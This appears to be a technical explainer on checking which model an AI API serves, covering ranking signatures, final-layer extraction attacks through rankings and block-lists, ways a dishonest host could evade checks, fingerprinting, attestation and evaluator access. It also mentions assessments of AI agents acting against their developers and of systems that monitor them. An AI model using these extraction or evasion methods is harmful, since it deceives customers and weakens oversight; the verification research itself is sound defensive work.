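For seven tokens and a width of 3, this gives 172 + 6 × 30 = 352, or 7 percent of the 5,040 conceivable orders. At more realistic sizes, such as 32,000 tokens and a width of 400, a model can produce only about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ orders. An order that one model has produced is therefore almost certainly impossible for an unrelated model.

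### Testing a ranking with a linear program

To test a ranking, a verifier needs the final layer and asks whether any vector $h$ could have produced that order. In the example, the order 2, 3, 4, 1 would require

$$h_2 > h_1 + h_2, \qquad h_1 + h_2 > h_1 - h_2, \qquad h_1 - h_2 > h_1$$

The second inequality holds only if $h_2$ is positive, and the third only if it is negative, so this model can't produce the order. The order 3, 2, 1, 4 is possible, for instance with $h$ = (1, 2).

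Real models have far too many linear inequalities to solve by hand, but linear programming, a standard method, can either find numbers that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. A full ranking of $v$ tokens gives $v - 1$ inequalities in $d$ unknowns. The verifier doesn't need to know the prompt. It doesn't need the temperature either, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

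A top-k ranking also gives $v - 1$ inequalities. Of these, $k - 1$ put the listed tokens in order, and the other $v - k$ keep every unlisted token below the last one on the list. A model can normally put any $d$ tokens in any order, because their rows are independent and some $h$ gives them whatever logits are required. A list of $d$ or fewer tokens is therefore normally impossible only if every $h$ that puts them in the right order also ranks some unlisted token above the last of them.

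The test is very sensitive to changes in the weights. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues found that after a single training step, every full ranking they tested was infeasible, meaning that no $h$ could produce it with the other version's final layer. This is partly because there are so many tokens. If the logits of 50,000 tokens are spread over 20 units, neighbors in the ranking are only 0.0004 apart on average, so a tiny change in the weights will swap some of them.

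### What the hardness theorem covers

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues call the ranking signature unforgeable because of a theorem about reconstructing the final layer. The verifier knows $W$ and has to find only $h$, so every inequality is linear. A forger who has only rankings knows neither $W$ nor $h$, so each inequality contains products of unknown weights and unknown entries of $h$, and a linear program can't solve the system.

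The theorem is that finding a final layer with exactly the same set of feasible rankings is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Fitting the ellipse in Finlayson and colleagues' earlier signature, by contrast, takes only polynomial time.

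The proof relies on an old problem about points in a plane. In a model of width 2, each token's row gives the coordinates of a point, and the ranking is the order of the points along the direction of $h$. As $h$ makes half a turn, the example model's order goes from 3142 to 3124, 3214, 2314 and finally 2413. Each pair of tokens swaps places exactly once during the half turn, so the last order is the reverse of the first.

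Mathematicians call a list of orders with this property an allowable sequence. According to *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications* (2018), Perrin conjectured in 1882 that every such sequence comes from some arrangement of points. The conjecture is false, and Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues give a counterexample, a sequence that points arranged in a pentagon almost produce. Deciding whether any arrangement of points produces a given sequence is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists call problems of this difficulty ∃ℝ-hard, and all of them are also NP-hard.

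This theorem concerns the worst case. Cryptographers want a stronger property, that almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find. The final layers of trained models could still be among the easy cases, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how hard ∃ℝ problems are on average.

Work on a closely related problem gives some reason for caution. An order type records, for every three points in a plane, whether they turn clockwise or counterclockwise. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists finding points that fit a given order type among the original problems of this class. In the worst case, the coordinates need an enormous number of digits. Van der Hoog, Miltzow and van Schaik proved in *Smoothed Analysis of Order Types* (2019) that this almost never happens after each point is moved by a small random amount. For 100 random points, a grid of roughly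 a million by a million is enough. They conclude that realistic cases are "much easier" than the worst ones. Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow extended the approach to a wide class of similar problems in *Smoothing the gap between NP and ER* (2019).

These results show that realistic cases have short solutions that can be checked quickly, as in ordinary NP problems, many of which are still very hard. A forger of a real model already knows that such a solution exists, because the provider's own weights are one, with perhaps 16 or 32 bits per number. The results don't give the forger a fast way to find those weights or an equivalent solution.

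The theorem also doesn't cover the easier task of forging a single ranking. If the final layer has no bias, a full ranking still passes the test when reversed, though it is useless as an answer. A ranking can also pass after two neighbors are swapped. In the example, two of the three possible swaps in 3124 give another feasible ranking. In general, the vectors $h$ that produce a given ranking fill a region with at least $d$ flat sides, and crossing a side normally swaps one pair of neighbors. At least $d$ of the $v - 1$ possible swaps therefore give a feasible ranking. For Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512 and about 50,000 tokens, a randomly chosen swap has at least a 1 percent chance of passing.

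A dishonest seller would need much more than this, because the forged list would have to begin with the tokens its cheap model prefers and put the rest in an order the expensive model could produce. Whether anyone can do this quickly without the expensive model's final layer is an open question. Someone can also save genuine rankings and reuse them in a different sequence, as with the ellipse.

### Recovering the final layer approximately

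Rankings reveal a good deal about the final layer even if they don't allow an exact copy. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, their rows in $W$ probably point in similar directions. With enough rankings, an outsider can estimate how similar the directions are for every pair of tokens.

The quick version of the attack applies the singular value method for logits to each token's rank instead of its score. A large drop after the $d$th singular value again reveals the width, and the first $d$ singular directions approximately span the model image that Finlayson and colleagues recovered from logprobs.

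The mathematics depends on three assumptions:

- The vectors $h$ follow a multidimensional bell curve that extends in all $d$ directions.
- Every token's logit varies by the same amount from prompt to prompt.
- For the quick version, the logits of different tokens are only weakly correlated.

Under the first assumption, the correlation $\rho$ between two tokens' logits follows from the correlation $\rho_S$ between their positions:

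$$\rho = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi \rho_S}{6}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.5 between positions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.518 between logits. The formula is nearly linear for weakly correlated tokens, so the quick version can use the positions directly.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues checked the first two assumptions on real vectors. The bell curve was only a rough approximation, since 10,000 vectors from a model looked markedly different from random ones. The assumption of equal variation held well in a sample of 66,000 vectors, except for a small group of tokens whose logits varied less.

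They then attacked a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with duplicates removed. The attack worked fairly well with vectors from real text and better with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution. More rankings improved the result, but slowly. The trend suggested that an almost exact copy would need an exponential number of rankings, if the method could reach one at all.

The best copy of the layer was far too inaccurate to forge the signature. Almost none of its full rankings were feasible for the real model, and even top-k rankings stopped matching when k reached 360 to 390. Approximate recovery is therefore compatible with the hardness theorem, because the attack recovers only the width and an approximation of the final layer, while forging the signature requires a layer with exactly the same set of feasible rankings.

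A customer can also collect rankings from an API that never returns them. If the API has a block-list, the customer can set the temperature to 0 and repeatedly ban whichever token the model writes. This produces the full ranking without any scores, so the block-list proposed as a defense in 2024 leaks the final layer too.

The attack would take many requests. Collecting one full ranking of Pythia-70M's vocabulary through a block-list takes about 50,000 requests, and the researchers used up to 65,536 rankings in the artificial version of their test. Collecting that many would take about 3.3 billion requests. A provider can also limit the length of the block-list. In early 2024, OpenAI let customers adjust the logits of at most 300 tokens per request, which would reveal the order of only the top 301 tokens.

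### How long the list should be

The proposal works only if k, the number of top tokens ranked, is large enough to show the model's signature but too small to expose its final layer. Very short lists are almost useless for identifying the model that produced them. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random final layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. When Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested random matrices with 10,000 tokens and a width of 100, most random rankings were feasible up to about k = 9, but few were by k = 16.

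Similar models are harder to tell apart. The researchers compared the Pythia-70M version used in the attack with another version trained on the same texts with the duplicates left in. The table shows what different values of k would mean for the version used in the attack.

| Number of ranked tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | The usual range of commercial APIs |
| About 370 | Half of 100 rankings are infeasible for the sister model |
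| 512 | Suggested setting, equal to the width |
| About 16,000 | The recovered final layer becomes closer to the real one than the sister model's is |
| About 50,000 | Full ranking |

The safe range for k in this model is therefore about 370 to 16,000. As a cautious general rule, the researchers suggest setting k equal to the width $d$. They found a similar trade-off for Olmo 3 8B, a much larger open-weight model with a width of 4,096. At $k = d$, the recovered layer still resembled the real one less than a different model's layer did.

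The upper limit depends on what counts as hiding the layer. Below 16,000, an outsider still learns something about the layer, but less than they would by guessing that it equals the sister model's. This standard is reasonable for a model with no closely related public models. A provider that has published an earlier version of its model might want a stricter one, since an attacker could start from that version and use the rankings to improve on it. The limit also applies to only one attack, and a better attack could lower it.

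### Obstacles to using it on a commercial API

Setting $k$ equal to $d$ reveals the model's width. A provider could choose another value within the safe range, though the singular values of the rankings might reveal the width anyway. This is probably the smallest of the obstacles, because the width alone is of little use to a competitor.

The length of the list is a bigger problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, among the OpenRouter providers it surveyed, Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 logprobs per position, xAI returned 8 and the others returned 20. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also lists 20 as a common limit. The suggested rule would require about 200 times that many tokens for a model with a width of 4,096.

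The list would also make responses much larger. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a ranking of 4,096 tokens takes about 8.7 kilobytes. A 500-token answer would need more than 4 megabytes for the rankings, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text. A provider could reduce this by returning rankings only on request and for only a few positions, since a single list can be enough for the test.

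Rounding could make an honest provider fail verification. In the BF16 format, which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to use for their logits, logits between 8 and 32 can take only 256 different values. If the top 4,096 logits all fell in that range, most tokens would tie with several others, and the API would have to order them arbitrarily. It might then return a ranking that no vector $h$ could produce exactly. A provider might have to compute the logits more precisely to offer reliable rankings. Otherwise, the verifier might have to ignore the order of nearly tied tokens, which would weaken the signature.

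Each check takes minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters. When Grivas and colleagues looked for tokens that can never come first, they found linear programs slow for vocabularies of more than 1,000 tokens. They used a faster approximate search to show that most tokens can come first, and used linear programs only for the rest. A verifier of rankings could try something similar, but would still need a linear program to prove that a ranking is infeasible. At three minutes per check, testing one position in each of 200 answers would take ten hours on a single machine. That is acceptable for an occasional audit or a lawsuit, but much too slow for checking every response.

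The most serious limit is that ordinary customers can't run the test, because it requires the exact final layer and the approximation they can recover from rankings isn't accurate enough. As with the ellipse, anyone can forge the signature of an open-weight model, and the provider of a closed model would have to give the final layer to a regulator or another trusted party. That party couldn't detect changes to the earlier layers.

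## API designs compared by what they leak and what they let outsiders check

For most closed models, the best compromise is probably an API that returns the logprobs of the top 20 or so tokens and doesn't let customers push other tokens into the list. Customers can then detect small changes to a model for cents a year but can't extract its final layer. No API design, however, lets the public check that a company's own endpoint serves the model it names. That check requires evidence from inside the company, which could come from cryptography, special hardware or an appointed evaluator.

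### Seven designs

For closed models, customers can use the table's identity checks on resellers but not on the model's maker. A dagger (†) in the table marks an inference from published results rather than a direct finding.

| What the API offers | What leaks | Checks it makes possible | Who must cooperate | Known evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Examples to imitate; rough clues to the model's size | Consistency, if customers can set the temperature near 0; identity, for swaps to a different model; attribution among known candidates | Nobody | Using the right model only for recognized tests; substituting on a few requests |
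| Top-k logprobs, no logit bias | The number format; better material for imitation; a rough width at great expense | Consistency, down to slight fine-tuning; identity, probably including compression†; attribution only by ruling candidates out† | Provider | Replaying stored answers to short test prompts |
| Logit bias, with logprobs taken before the bias | The same, plus the width and final layer through a slower text-only search | The same, plus checks of the model image at a high price† | Provider | The same |
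| Logit bias and logprobs, unrestricted | The width and final layer, cheaply; hidden prompts in some products | All three, using the model image | Provider | Forging the image; changing only the earlier layers |
| Top-k rankings, with k near the width | The width; a coarse copy of the final layer | All three, for whoever holds the real final layer; consistency for customers† | Provider and a trusted holder of the final layer | Reusing genuine rankings; changing only the earlier layers |
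| Logprobs with secret noise | Little about the width under known attacks | Consistency, if the noise is stable†; identity and attribution only with the provider's help† | Provider | Blaming a mismatch on the noise† |
| Full scores for vetted auditors only | The width and final layer, to the auditors† | All three, for the auditors† | Provider and auditors | Giving auditors a different model from customers† |

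Logit bias adds little to monitoring because logprob tracking uses only the top logprobs. A provider that keeps it for customers who need to control the text's format can calculate the logprobs before applying the bias, as OpenAI does, and accept the risk of the slower text-only search.

Short lists of logprobs used to be common. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that seven returned at least one logprob per token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* suggests that providers could run the same logprob test on their own production systems. It cites three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Internal tracking might have caught such changes sooner.

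Complete logprob lists also let outsiders attribute a single output to a model and give them evidence of what kind of update a provider has made. Courts and regulators need these abilities more than ordinary customers do, so a provider could reserve complete lists for vetted auditors. The auditors would have to check that their endpoint serves the same model as the public one. If the public endpoint returns its top 20 logprobs, they can buy access anonymously and compare those logprobs with the ones from their own endpoint.

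Rankings would give the public one check that doesn't depend on a trusted party. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if someone posts what they say are the leaked weights of a closed model, anyone with a few rankings from the model's API can test whether the posted final layer could have produced those rankings.

Boyle and colleagues derive their secret noise from a keyed hash of the internal vector $h$, which often differs slightly between identical requests to a busy commercial service. Any difference gives unrelated noise, so customers would see erratic logprobs, and an attacker could average the noise away by repeating a request. In their tests, noise that differed between requests began to fail after about 40 repetitions. They also mention hashing the text of the prompt instead, which avoids the problem.

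### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then sends a proof with each answer, showing that a model with those weights computed the scores. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust the provider.

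The obstacle is the time these proofs take. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed 986 seconds to make the commitment for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof then took 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and covered one forward pass, a single run of the network. The most recent figure in the paper is for a general-purpose system from 2025, which took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

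They also repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. A transformer can process a finished answer in one pass, so a single proof might cover all the tokens' scores and bring the time back down to minutes. That delay could be acceptable for an occasional spot check of a small model, but not for every answer from a much larger commercial one.

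A proof also doesn't show that the committed weights belong to the model that safety testers examined. For anyone to check this, the testers would have to record the commitment when they tested the model.

### Fingerprints of internal values

TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs much less computation because it replaces the proof with a sample of the model's internal values. For each checked position, the provider compactly encodes the 128 largest numbers in the last internal vector and their places in it. A verifier who has the weights runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for rounding.

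Such methods typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token. A verifier can often check a finished text three to five times as fast as the provider can generate it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many at once.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC misses small deviations such as compression because it uses one threshold for all models. The values it records contain enough information to detect them, since a classifier fitted to each model detected 4-bit compression from a few tokens. Their version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the internal vector by a random matrix to produce a much shorter one. It detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens and sent 25 to 75 percent less data than existing methods.

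Another method, LOGIC, uses the top 20 logprobs at selected positions instead of internal values, so an ordinary list of logprobs can serve as a fingerprint. This would be safer for a closed model, because internal values might reveal something about the model to anyone who received them.

Fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A dishonest host could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the real one to get genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues' own figures suggest that this would save money, although they argue that it saves nothing because the host still has to run the real model. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, and processing text is three to five times as fast as generating it, the host pays 30 to 43 percent of what an honest host would. It still needs enough memory for both models.

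### Checking the choice of tokens

Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, closes this gap by also checking the random draw. The customer and the host agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random numbers the software will use. Many programs choose a token by adding a different random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can repeat the draw.

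In the soup example, "hot", "cold" and "salty" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.2, 1.6 and 0.5, the totals are 2.2, 2.6 and 0.5, so an honest host must write "cold". A compressed copy with logits of 2.1 for "hot" and 0.6 for "cold" would get totals of 2.3 and 2.2 and write "hot". The verifier scores that token by the gap between the two totals in the trusted copy, 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4. A token from an honest host scores 0 unless the top two totals are so close that rounding changes which is larger.

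Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens from an honest provider matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller deviations, such as storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took up to about 5,000 tokens to detect.

A simpler test, which measures the average surprisal of the host's tokens under a trusted copy of the model, is easier to fool. When the researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched, that test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked. Token-DiFR had trouble only with the smallest deviations in the largest model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and only when the researchers allowed for several kinds of hardware at once.

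The method adds no overhead for the host, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, already accepts seeds. The verifier needs the weights, so the provider of a closed model would have to share them with an auditor or run the check itself. An internal check would still have some value for finding faults such as one of Anthropic's in 2025, which stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens.

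### Making answers exactly repeatable

Verification would be simpler if the same request always gave the same answer, because a verifier could rerun the request and look for any difference. With ordinary software, the answers can vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and gave 80 different answers.

One solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic regardless of which requests share a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead generates tokens at ordinary speed, rechecks them using arithmetic in a fixed order, and regenerates from any point where the two results disagree.

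Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested fixed arithmetic on an open-weight Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. The model gave byte-identical answers to 70 prompts in all ten runs of each, and the answers still matched with eight senders at once. When Suzuki turned fixed arithmetic off, answers to 58 of the 70 prompts varied. Fixed arithmetic made the run take 18 percent longer. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system built this way, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

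The verifier has to use the same type of hardware as the provider. When Suzuki ran the full document-checking system on another type of GPU, 34 of its 776 conclusions changed. A provider with several types of machine would have to tell the verifier which type produced each answer, and the verifier would need a machine of each type.

### Trusted hardware

Some recent processors support attestation, which lets customers check what software is running. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the programs it loads and signs a report of the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The model's software then hashes the weights and opens an encrypted connection that only it can read. Customers can check the report to confirm that their requests go to that program.

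Cai and colleagues built such a service with Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The main program runs on the CPU, so the CPU must support attestation as well as the GPU. With one request at a time, protection reduced the service's speed from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, speed fell by less than 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. A busy provider would therefore lose little capacity, though the wait for the first token grew by 16 percent.

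The weights can stay secret, but outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model. For a closed model, customers can only check whether the hash has changed since last month. A matching hash is strong evidence that the model is the same, but they could confirm which model it is only if a regulator or evaluator had recorded the hash of the model it tested.

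Attestation shifts trust from the provider to the chip manufacturer. The provider still has physical control of the machine, so the guarantee fails if the provider can extract the signing key or tamper with the chip. Attestation covers only the software inside the protected area. If a safety classifier or a rule for routing requests runs elsewhere, the provider can change it without affecting the attestation report.

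### Access for appointed evaluators

A provider can also give outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, including METR, to work inside the company within an agreed scope. The organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

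METR's earlier work inside these companies examined the AI agents they use internally, not which model customers get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. In another exercise, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring these agents. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

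An evaluator with enough access could establish things that no API test can. It could compare the weights on the production servers with those that safety testers examined, read the hidden prompts and inspect the routing rules. It would also notice a change to the earlier layers, which the signatures don't detect. But the agreed scope has to include these checks, and someone has to repeat them after every update. The public would also have to trust the evaluator's independence and competence, and the company's choice of redactions.

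Evaluators could do this with less work by using attestation. They could examine a model once and publish its hash, and customers' software could then check every connection against that hash.

### A hospital with a version-pinned closed model

Suppose a hospital uses a closed model to sort referrals by urgency. It has pinned a dated version that the provider promises not to change, and has validated that version on past cases. The hospital mainly needs a consistency check, so that it knows when the validation is out of date.

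Rerunning the old cases every month and looking for different answers would give results that are hard to interpret, because a model can answer the same prompt differently when it is repeated. Suzuki asked seven commercial models, each through two services, whether documents about medical devices met certain requirements. He sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, at least one conclusion changed.

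When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same prompt twice on the same day through Anthropic's own API, it reached different conclusions 8.1 percent of the time. If the hospital's cases varied as much, about six of 70 would change from one month to the next without any update, so eight or nine changes would be weak evidence of one. Repeating each case only partly solves this, because a model that departs from its usual answer 45 percent of the time would still give that answer in five straight runs about one time in 20.

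Two of Suzuki's other results would matter to the hospital:

- Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent conclusions within each day, but a few changed between the two days under the same model name. An unannounced update could explain this, though so could a difference in how Google ran the model.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 varied in its exact output on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's API but on only two through Amazon's. The hospital should therefore record which service it validated as well as which model.

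An API that returns top-k logprobs but doesn't accept a logit bias would be enough for the basic check. Tracking would cost the hospital almost nothing, though revalidating after an alarm would cost much more. The hospital should still rerun its own cases occasionally to catch changes outside the model, such as a new safety classifier.

If the hospital uses a reasoning model that returns no logprobs, it has to rely on repeated text tests. Suzuki's commercial tests cost $1,291 in total, or no more than about $46 to test one model on one service for one day. A hospital could afford that every month, though the test would be far less sensitive than one using logprobs. Volunteers may not keep running such tests for everyone else. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

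The hospital might also want to know whether its pinned version is the one that passed an outside safety review, which no list of scores can show. The provider would have to pay for attestation or give an evaluator access, and would probably pass the cost on to customers.

Long-term records are a separate problem because AI companies retire model versions with months' notice, while European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for medical devices for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. A hospital with similar duties can save the answers, but it can't reproduce them after the version is gone. If it needs to reproduce answers, it has to run an open-weight model on its own machines, pay for the hardware and accept the slower arithmetic.

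### A customer of a firm that hosts an open-weight model

A small company pays a host for a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model at full precision but suspects it's getting a 4-bit copy. It needs to check the model's identity, and it can download the full-precision weights as a reference.

The final layer is already public, so the host has no reason to hide it and could offer logprobs and logit bias without restriction. But even a text-only API is enough for the company to check the host, if the API accepts seeds and discloses its settings. The company sends its ordinary requests with seeds and saves the answers, then briefly rents a suitable GPU to check a random sample with Token-DiFR. The host can't route the tests to a better model, because the company chooses the sample afterward.

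The customer pays for the GPU time, and the host pays almost nothing. If the host doesn't accept seeds, the customer can send some requests at a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. However, a host could recognize those requests more easily. The customer could instead use average surprisal on its ordinary traffic, but this takes about five to ten times as many tokens to detect compression and is easier to fool.

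Customers don't each have to repeat this work. The model's developer already has the weights and hardware to do it, and its reputation suffers when hosts serve poor copies. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of the model with its own and found that some were only 61 to 72 percent similar in how they used tools. A developer or a marketplace such as OpenRouter could publish such checks regularly and spread the cost among the customers who benefit.
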